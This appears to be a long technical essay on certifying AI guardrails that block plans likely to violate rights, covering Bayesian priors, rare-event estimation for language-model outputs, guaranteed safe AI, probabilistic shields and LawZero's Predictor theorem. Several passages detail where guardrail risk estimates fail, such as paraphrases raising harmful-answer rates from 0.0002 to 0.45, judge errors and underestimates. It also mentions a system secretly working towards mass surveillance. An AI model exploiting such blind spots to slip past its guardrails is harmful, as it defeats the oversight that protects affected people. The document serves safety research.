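A developer usually knows something about a guardrail before testing it, for example from earlier versions or an analysis of its design. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the test record, but it requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible violation rate. Few people could honestly state a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced for safety-critical systems, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the method as a response to the difficulty of finding a prior that captures all of an assessor's views and nothing more.

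Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that the violation rate is at most p₀ with probability c. The test is meant to show that it is at most p, a higher rate. The worst prior puts the probability c exactly at p₀ and the rest just above p, because among all unacceptable rates, that one is most likely to produce a clean record. After n plans without a violation, the confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

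c(1 − p₀)^n / [ c(1 − p₀)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n ].

The table applies this to a limit of one in a million, with p₀ at one in ten million.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean plans needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior thus replaces millions of tests, and in the last row it replaces all of them. It saves much less when the required confidence is very high. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence still needs 12.9 million clean plans to reach 99.9999%, compared with 13.8 million in the earlier table.

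A prior also gives a much lower limit on the risk from the next plan. With 90% confidence beforehand and three million clean plans, the chance that the next plan violates a right is at most about 1.1 in ten million, even under the worst prior. Without any prior, the limit of p + δ is just above 5%, because it allows for a guardrail that violates a right every time. The Bayesian calculation excludes such a guardrail because it could not have produced the clean record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of this kind for software that must run without failure in future.

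The drawback is that the certificate depends on somebody's initial belief, and for a new rights module it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a rate of one in ten million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found further problems when they dropped the assumption that tests are independent. In their examples from nuclear safety and self-driving cars, an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not bother to test, because a growing record of successes eventually lowers the assessor's confidence. In some scenarios, a record with no failures even leaves the assessor less confident than a record with a few.

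If all the outcomes depend on one hidden factor, a million successes may provide little more evidence than one, and such a factor would produce an unbroken run of successes. For example, three million courtyard crossings may all look lawful because the labeller believes that the right to private life does not cover courtyards, in which case they amount to a single trial of that legal question.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

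Other methods estimate small risks from far fewer samples. Importance sampling draws cases from an artificial source in which the rare event is common, then gives each case a weight to undo the distortion. Suppose that a robot violates a right only when it meets a child in the dark, which happens on one crossing in 10,000, and that 1% of those meetings end in a violation. The true risk is one in a million. A developer simulates 1,000 crossings and puts a child in the dark in half of them, which leads to about five violations. The simulation makes the meetings 5,000 times too common, so each violation counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is

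5 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.000001.

A thousand simulated crossings have been enough to estimate a risk that would otherwise take millions. But if the developer doesn't think to simulate children crossing in the dark, the estimated risk to those children is zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a method that does not need an example of the rare event. The paper introduced the test that Parulekar and Liu later used, which is to estimate the very small probability that a small language model, given random text, ranks a particular word or symbol first. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each method roughly 65,000.

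The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces an output. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. They combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare output.

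The table converts their average squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means the estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | Smallest model (1 layer) | Largest model (4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every event | 13 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each input word chosen separately | 4 | 7 |
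| Importance sampling, input words chosen together | 6 | 5 |

All these figures make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other events whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know such probabilities in practice, since the method is supposed to find them.

Parulekar and Liu found that, without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave the rarest events an estimated probability of zero, which would let a plan pass any threshold. Their own staged method avoided most of these zeros, but its errors still varied widely from event to event. Their standard deviation was equivalent to a factor of between 5 and about 1,300, depending on the model and the type of input, compared with 4 to about 60 for activation extrapolation.

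Repeating the calculation does not expose these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times on the same event, the results typically differed by less than 30%, even where they were all far from the truth. The errors seem to depend heavily on how common the method assumes extreme activations are. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 events on the most difficult type of input under different assumptions. None of the estimates was 1,000 or more times too low when they assumed extreme activations were fairly common, compared with 92% when they assumed a bell curve. They describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

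*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. It samples from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights the results to match the original model's probabilities. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and the paper reports estimating risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

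Their check is weakest for the smallest risks. They compared the estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples and left out the requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. That would happen 37% of the time if the true risk were one in 10,000.

Rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one harmful request and one model, the estimated risk was 0.0002, but it was 0.45 for the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases, none of them designed to get past the model's safeguards. A low estimate for one description of a plan may therefore not hold for a slightly different description. Angell and colleagues also note that the language models they used as judges make mistakes. Importance sampling cannot correct these mistakes, because its weights recover the rate at which the judge would flag the original model's answers, including the harmless ones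 it flags wrongly. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, the estimate approaches 0.001 even if the true risk is one in a million.

### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

A developer who has tested 1,000 situations may want to know how dangerous the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from how the largest risks grow as the number of cases rises:

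1. Measure the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Plot these on a scale where the theory of extreme values predicts a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in actual use.

In tests, forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests predicted the highest chance that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would make a model produce specific dangerous information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time.

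Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. Since 72% were off by a factor of ten at most, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000, using the same kind of average. With the threshold at 0.001, a forecast that is 3,000 times too low would let through a plan that is practically certain to violate a right.

The method might suit rights modules, because it could indicate that some untested courtyard is likely to be far riskier than any in the test. But Jones and colleagues assume that new requests come from the same source as the test requests, and they never forecast more than about 1,000 times beyond their data. Like the other methods for rare events, theirs gives an estimate but no guarantee on its error.

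### Bounds that hold only from below

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) gives lower bounds on very small risks that hold with certainty, not just at some confidence level. A language model writes an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a given answer by multiplying those of its pieces. The model gives only one answer at a time, so the probabilities of different answers can be added. If someone finds three harmful answers to a request, with probabilities of 0.0000002, 0.0000001 and 0.0000001, the probability of a harmful answer to that request is at least 0.0000004.

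In one test, Nazeri and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.000000425 on the probability that a small model would give a harmful answer to a single request. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 0.052 at 95% confidence. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds, and the upper one is about 120,000 times the lower.

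A lower bound on the risk can show that a system is unsafe, but it cannot show that it is safe. If regulators allowed a risk of at most one in ten million, this result would be enough to reject the model for that request, even though ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. A low bound may mean that harmful answers are rare or that the search missed most of them, and further searching can only raise it. In some of the tests the bound was zero, which is uninformative because no system's risk can be below zero.

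Adding up the probabilities of harmless answers could also give an upper bound, since the risk cannot exceed 1 minus their total. But proving a risk below 0.001 this way would require finding harmless answers that together cover 99.9% of the model's responses. That could take a huge number of answers, because an answer made of 100 pieces, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of only about one in 10³⁰. Harmful answers are easier to add up because Nazeri and colleagues treat an answer as harmful once it contains harmful content, whatever follows, so they can count all its continuations at once. They can't do this for a harmless beginning, because it can still lead to a harmful end. The upper bound therefore comes from sampling, and reducing it to one in a million takes about three million sampled answers, all of them harmless.

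Even the lower bounds depend on the labels. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word or phrase from a short list, but a harmless answer might contain one too. Each bound also covers only one request with fixed wording.

A further obstacle is that a rights module needs a model of the world. To add up the ways in which a plan could violate a right, the system needs the probabilities of events such as a resident being at the window or the adjudicator objecting, and a language model supplies only the probabilities of its own possible answers.

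## Can a model of the world bound the risk of a single plan?

A model of the world can put a limit on the risk of a single plan, even if nobody has tried a plan like it. Labelled examples alone give no useful limit for such a plan. If a model covers how the residents of a courtyard move, what the robot's cameras record and how the adjudicator rules, a program can calculate how likely the robot's crossing tomorrow is to violate a right. The result applies to the real courtyard only if the model is accurate enough, or if an accurate model is among the candidates that the system treats as plausible.

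### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a proof or a bound of this kind. The guarantee requires three components:

1. A world model describes what would happen as a result of the system's output.
2. A safety specification defines which of those results are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks the system, or a single plan, against the specification within the world model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that others can audit.

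The AI system can remain a black box, because the proof only has to cover what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives examples, with their levels in brackets.

| Component | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the property holds in every possible world (5) |
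| Safety specification | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets (2) | Formal logic with trained components for human concepts (4) | Everything people might want in any context (7) |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, one that at least shows how much a finite search has left uncovered. A language model that reads treaty text and predicts the adjudicator's answer is a level 2 specification. A module's specification could reach level 4 by expressing the adjudicator's questions in logic, defining a violation as an interference with a relevant right that no legal ground justifies. The module would then use a trained predictor only for terms such as "justifies".

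### Adding the model's own error

Suppose the verifier proves that, within the model, a plan with n = 100 steps violates a right with probability at most p = 0.000001. Suppose also that at each step the model's predictions differ from reality by at most ε = 0.0001 in total variation, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in reality.

Imagine running the model and reality side by side. One can pair their random outcomes so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and therefore at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As long as they agree, the real plan violates a right only if the modelled plan does. This gives

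true risk ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ p + nε.

With these numbers, the true risk may reach about 0.01, which is 10,000 times the proved figure. Even if the verifier proved that the modelled plan could never violate a right, the true risk could still reach about 0.01. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same factor, (1 − ε)^n, to show how doubts about a model weaken a proof.

To add no more than one in a million, the model's error would have to be at most one in 100 million per step. Confirming that by observation would take about 300 million steps without a disagreement between model and reality, even if every disagreement were visible. Steps are much easier to collect than rulings, because a robot can compare predicted and actual movements thousands of times a day without needing a lawyer or violating anyone's rights. But these comparisons don't test the legal part of the model. If the model wrongly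 excludes courtyards from the right to private life, correct predictions of movement won't reveal the mistake, however many there are.

The formula also describes a worst case, because it assumes every disagreement leads to a violation. Only errors that understate the danger matter, so Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overestimate danger where they cannot be exact. Human behaviour is hard to model both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to prove the plan is safe for each one.

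In the courtyard, the model would no longer include the estimate that a resident is at a window 2% of the time, so the verifier would have to allow for somebody at every window. The plan could then pass only if the robot avoided recognisable images whatever the residents did, for example by blurring each frame before storing it. Engineers can test how often blurring fails. But the verifier would reject unblurred filming even in a courtyard that is nearly always empty.

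### Blocking actions with a probabilistic shield

A probabilistic shield performs this kind of calculation while a system is running. Jansen and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. Their world model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every next state. For each action, the shield calculates the chance of reaching a forbidden state within k steps if the system takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

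risk_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min_a′ risk_(k−1)(s′, a′).

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk in a forbidden state is 1.

Suppose the robot is at the courtyard gate. If it enters, there is a 0.9 chance that the courtyard is empty, in which case the safest way to continue has a risk of 0.0001. There is a 0.1 chance that it meets people, in which case the safest way to continue has a risk of 0.002. Entering therefore has a risk of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029, compared with 0.0001 for going around by the street.

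The shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks those that are riskier by more than a chosen factor. A factor of ten would allow the robot to enter, whereas a factor of two would send it around. Unlike a guardrail with a fixed threshold τ, this rule always permits at least one action, even a very dangerous one if all the others are worse.

Shielding's calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* contrasts shielding with its own bounds, which do not require knowing the true model.

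### Can anyone build a good enough model?

The most obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both replies are sound, but neither lowers the bound on a plan's risk. If including the model's uncertainty raises the bound to 0.01, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 will still block the plan.

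They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would itself show that accurate models are possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can check. The argument is weaker still for everyday rights, because an AI system can violate them without an accurate model of the world, as when a robot films a bedroom by accident.

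Specifications raise a different problem, because a word such as "harm" has disputed edge cases, and a measurable substitute may stop matching the word's meaning once a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety need a specification too, and that AI systems could help people find cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also consider cautious specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

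Negative rights suit cautious specifications. A violation requires an interference, so a proof that a plan interferes with nobody's privacy, property or body would make legal justification irrelevant. "Stores no recognisable image of a person at home" would be easier to specify than "stores no image that a court would consider unjustified". But many useful plans interfere with somebody slightly and lawfully, and a list of interferences can omit any that nobody foresaw.

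Proofs have also been extremely laborious to write, even for simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. People would not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small program that humans can inspect is enough to check it.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme to make such proofs practical. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. This was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", a component much like a guardrail.

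The programme has since cancelled a planned strand on training specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she reports that the £18 million for that strand went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

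The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that act in the physical world, which would have been closer to a delivery robot. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

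Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because programmers can often define exactly what software must not do. As evidence that such proofs work in practice, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. No comparable test exists for a model of how people use a courtyard or how a court weighs their privacy against preventing theft.

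Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these carefully. One part of the programme concerns how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. A rights module would face both problems even if proofs took no effort.

### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

If nobody knows which model is right, a system can keep several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* assumes a list of theories, each a candidate model of how the world behaves, including which outcomes are violations. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are the posterior.

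The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Averaging their estimates works well if the majority agrees with that person, but it can hide a warning if the right member is in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most danger would be safe, but that member may be barely credible. The paper therefore takes the highest risk estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

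Suppose the courtyard robot has three theories of how the adjudicator treats its filming.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a violation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courtyard is like a street | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The adjudicator weighs each case | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| A courtyard is part of the home | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is the sum of the last column, 0.0087. A guardrail that compared this average with a threshold of 0.01 would approve the plan.

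The system ranks the theories by posterior and chooses a cut-off α between 0 and 1. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the street theory qualifies automatically because it is ranked first. The threshold for the case-by-case theory is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, and its posterior is 0.09, so it qualifies too. The home theory does not qualify, because its threshold is 0.05 and its posterior is only 0.01. The highest risk among the plausible theories is therefore 0.02, and the guardrail blocks the plan.

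### Why the true theory stays plausible

A bound on the true risk requires the true theory to be in the plausible set. It could drop out if the data happened to be misleading, but the paper shows that this is unlikely. Let w be the current posterior of the true theory, and let W = 1/w, which rises as the true theory loses credibility. The next observation is z. The true theory gives it probability P*(z), and the average of all theories, weighted by their posteriors, gives it M(z). By Bayes' rule,

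new W = W × M(z)/P*(z).

Reality produces z with probability P*(z), so the expected value of the new W is

Σ P*(z) × W × M(z)/P*(z) = W × Σ M(z) ≤ W.

The sum includes only observations that have positive probability under the true theory, so the values of M(z) add up to at most 1. W is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

For example, suppose the true theory gives a violation probability 0.2, the only other theory gives it probability 0.6, and each theory has a posterior of 0.5. W is then 2. The average of the two theories gives a violation probability 0.4, so a violation raises W to 2 × 0.4/0.2 = 4, and no violation lowers it to 2 × 0.6/0.8 = 1.5. Under the true theory, the expected value of W is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before.

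Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the chance that such a quantity ever rises far above its starting value. The paper explains it by treating W as the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell it if it reached that price, and make money on average. The chance must therefore be at most δ.

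For the true theory, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The combined posterior in the plausibility test is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α passes. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

the true theory stays plausible at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk in the set is then at least the true risk, for every plan the system considers.

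The data do not have to be exchangeable. The robot may learn, change its behaviour and enter new districts, as long as the true theory describes those situations correctly. The result also applies directly to rights, because it treats harm as any yes-or-no event. It needs data that carry information about violations, and the paper leaves how to produce them to future work.

### What the guarantee costs

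Suppose the robot's designers want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05, and believe the true theory had a prior of at least 0.1. Then α must be below 0.005. The home theory's posterior of 0.01 now qualifies, and the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.6. The average of 0.0087 is a reasonable best guess, but it is about 70 times too low if the home theory is true.

The paper also gives a simpler bound, which divides the largest product of posterior and risk by δ times the prior. In the example, this is 0.006/0.005 = 1.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

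More data can reduce the bound quickly if the theories make very different predictions. Suppose the adjudicator examines one crossing with the cameras running and finds no violation. The home theory gave this outcome only a 0.4 chance, so the theory's posterior falls to 0.004. With α = 0.0049, the theory is no longer plausible, and the bound drops from 0.6 to 0.02. Reducing the bound from 0.02 to 0.001 takes about 157 such rulings in total, because the case-by-case theory also predicts that violations are uncommon.

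By contrast, certifying a violation rate of 0.001 from test results alone takes about 3,000 plans without a violation. The saving comes entirely from assuming that one of these three theories is true. It shrinks if the list also includes a theory with a rate of 0.002, because distinguishing that theory from the street theory by a factor of 1,000 takes about 22,000 rulings on average.

A long list of theories also makes the bound more cautious and harder to compute. If the true theory is one of a million with equal priors, α must be below 0.00000005 for 95% confidence. Even when one theory has a posterior of 0.9, the other 999,999 would all pass the test if they shared the remaining 0.1 equally, and any of them could block the plan. Finding the most pessimistic theory would require a difficult search before every decision.

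As with any bound at 95% confidence, the 0.05 chance that the guarantee fails has to be added to the bound on risk. It is added only once for the robot's whole future, because it covers the chance that the true theory ever drops out of the set. A designer who wants to add only 0.0005 needs an α a hundred times smaller.

If the data are independent draws from one source and all the theories make different predictions about them, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The paper proves that, from some point on, the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk gives a risk at least as high as the true risk. The theorem gives no way to tell when that point has been reached. In the table, the home theory has the largest product, so this rule also gives 0.6.

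Some theories can't be told apart, however much data the system collects. For example, one theory might count a violation whenever a right is violated, and another only when somebody records the violation. They predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and uses the higher of their risk estimates, which is useful when many victims never complain.

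### The exploding bandit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* tests several guardrails in a simulated game. The player has a slot machine with ten arms, and each arm visibly has or lacks each of ten features. A hidden list determines which features increase the reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories about what is on the list. Rewards also vary randomly. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion, just as a business's most profitable plans might be the most likely to violate rights.

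The simulated agent plays up to 25 rounds. It usually chooses arms it expects to give high rewards, and it updates its theories after every reward. A guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. The game also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm. The results over 10,000 games were as follows.

| Basis of the guardrail's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, many with a limit of 0.1 |
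| Average of all theories | No deaths with a strict limit, frequent deaths with a looser one, generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 0 | Few deaths, but almost no actions allowed and little reward |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 1 | Few actions blocked and frequent deaths |

Deaths occur under the true theory because the risk is repeated. If every round has a 0.1 chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 rounds is 93%. More permissive settings of α increased the reward at first, but as the limits loosened further, early deaths began to reduce it. With intermediate values of α, the pessimistic guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

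The theorem covers only the cautious settings. Each of the 1,024 theories has a prior of about 0.001, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. With larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but these overestimates came mostly from fairly safe arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to underestimates, which are the worst kind of error for a guardrail.

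The game was also an easy case, because the true theory was always on the list and the computer could calculate every posterior. A rights module would have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, as in the approximate Bayesian methods that developers already use for language models. The paper leaves open how to correct for the errors of this approximation and how to limit excessive caution, though it suggests that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

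### If no theory is true

The guarantee fails if the true theory is not on the list. The paper illustrates this with a coin, and the same can happen with rulings. Suppose the adjudicator finds a violation in half of all cases of some kind, but the robot has only two theories, with violation rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a prior of 0.5 each. If either theory were true, an α just below 0.05 would keep it plausible forever with probability 90%.

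Each ruling that finds a violation multiplies the odds of the 0.8 theory by four, and each ruling that finds none divides them by four. If rulings of no violation outnumber the others by three, the 0.2 theory has a posterior of 98.5% and the other theory is no longer plausible. The guardrail then reports a risk of at most 0.2 when the true risk is 0.5. After 100 rulings, the chance of this error is 38%. More data don't help, because the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

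Usually, one wrong theory fits better than the others, and with independent data the posterior settles on the theory that predicts the observations best on average. That theory may still be badly wrong about rare cases. For example, a theory that ignores whether anyone sleeps rough in a courtyard could predict most rulings well but understate the risk to people who sleep there.

One way to avoid leaving out the truth is to allow an enormous range of theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues consider theories that are computer programs of any length, with a prior that strongly favours short ones. They argue that this covers every known scientific model. But if the prior halves with each additional binary digit, a true theory 1,000 digits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. For almost any plan, at least one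 of the countless theories above that cut-off would probably imply a high risk. The true theory's posterior may rise quickly, but the theorem does not guarantee when.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A different theorem seems to make calibration automatic for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster who predicts events one at a time and learns each outcome before the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution over every possible sequence of outcomes. Let q_i be the forecast for event i, and let V_i be 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to

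(1/n) Σ (V_i − q_i) → 0

as n grows. The same holds on any infinite selection of events, as long as the decision to include each one uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand.

The proof treats each forecast as a fair bet, meaning that V_i − q_i has an expected value of zero given what the forecaster knows. The errors therefore tend to cancel out. For 10,000 plans with q = 0.001, the average error is typically about 0.0003 under the forecaster's own probabilities, and it shrinks as the number of plans grows.

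The approved plans are a permissible selection because the guardrail approves them before anyone knows their outcomes. A Bayesian rights module must therefore assign probability 1 to the claim that the long-run violation rate among approved plans will not exceed τ. This guarantee concerns the module's beliefs, not the true violation rate. Suppose a module treats every plan as an independent event with a risk of 0.001, regardless of past outcomes. It is coherent, and it must be certain that in the long run about one plan in 1,000 will violate a right. If the true rate is 0.05, it will keep reporting 0.001 no matter how many violations it observes. Dawid regarded the theorem's implications as "destructive" for the idea that coherence is enough.

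The theorem also depends on the feedback. In the courtyard example with an average risk of 0.003, the right may or may not cover the footage. Without rulings, the module would report 0.003 for all 1,000 crossings, even though its own model puts the true rate at either 0.006 or zero. With rulings, the first violation would raise the estimate to 0.006, and 1,000 crossings without one would lower it to about 0.000015. Most of a robot's plans never receive a ruling, so the theorem does not apply to them, even if the module's own probabilities are taken as correct.

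### Belot's criticism

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks such theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), he examines related results that imply Bayesians must be certain their beliefs will converge to the truth. He argues that the theorems require a kind of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Suppose a module estimates the probability that violations will eventually stop for good. The module is open-minded, meaning that whatever data it has received, some further run of outcomes would lead it to conclude that they will stop and another would lead it to conclude that they won't. In one possible world, no violation occurs until the module assigns a 99% probability to their having stopped. Then one occurs, followed by a clean period long enough to bring the probability back to 99%, and this cycle repeats forever. The module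 therefore becomes almost certain, again and again, that the violations have stopped, although they never do.

Belot shows that such failures are typical in a precise topological sense. However a sequence begins, it can continue in a way that leads to failure, and the sequences that avoid failure form a small set in that topological sense. Yet the module must assign a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it fails permanently.

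Elga (2016) replies in *Bayesian Humility* that this certainty depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Bayesians who reject the rule may doubt that they will converge. Others can reply that ordinary probability theory allows a set to be topologically large and still very unlikely.

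A guardrail module's confidence in its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated. The criticism is convincing on this point, whichever side is right about rationality, because every coherent module has that confidence, including one that always reports 0.001. The evidence has to come from outcomes that somebody else checks. The dispute is also about infinite sequences, but a city needs to know about the next 10,000 plans.

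### What LawZero's theorem covers

LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is developing the Scientist AI around a "Predictor" that would approximate a Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues published a formal safety argument for it in July 2026. The training data would separate direct observations from claims. If a company writes that its cameras respect privacy, the data would record only that the company made this claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, which is meant to keep it from developing goals of its own.

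The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It does not bound the risk of a plan. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no predictions at all, by more than a chosen amount. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

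Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages per user. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. (The theorem itself does not assume independence.)

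This argument doesn't carry over to most violations a delivery robot might commit. The robot could film one bedroom because of a single underestimate. With the same illustrative figure, one Predictor in 100 would make that error, so R would be 0.01 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem is more relevant to a system that secretly works towards mass surveillance than to a robot that makes an ordinary mistake.

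It also defines danger by the posterior's estimate of the harm. Bengio and colleagues state that safety is relative to the posterior, and that honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power are out of scope. Suppose the training data contain almost nothing about people who sleep in courtyards, and the posterior puts the risk to them of a crossing at 0.001 when the true risk is 0.0055. A Predictor that reports 0.001 matches the posterior exactly, so it could approve repeated crossings without counting as dangerous.

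Bengio and colleagues treat calibration as a separate part of their argument. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if it rarely reports near-certainty when the posterior is less certain. For example, a failure at the level of 0.002 is an estimate below 0.001 when the posterior is above 0.002. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it will face in use, which is most of what a developer would need to establish. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still answer some questions overconfidently.

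Approving each answer separately also does not guarantee that all the answers together are safe. Suppose each answer is allowed to multiply the odds of harm by up to 1.1, and the effects compound. A hundred answers could then multiply the odds by nearly 14,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of more than 1%. Bengio and colleagues treat safety over the whole sequence as an additional assumption that developers must check for each use.

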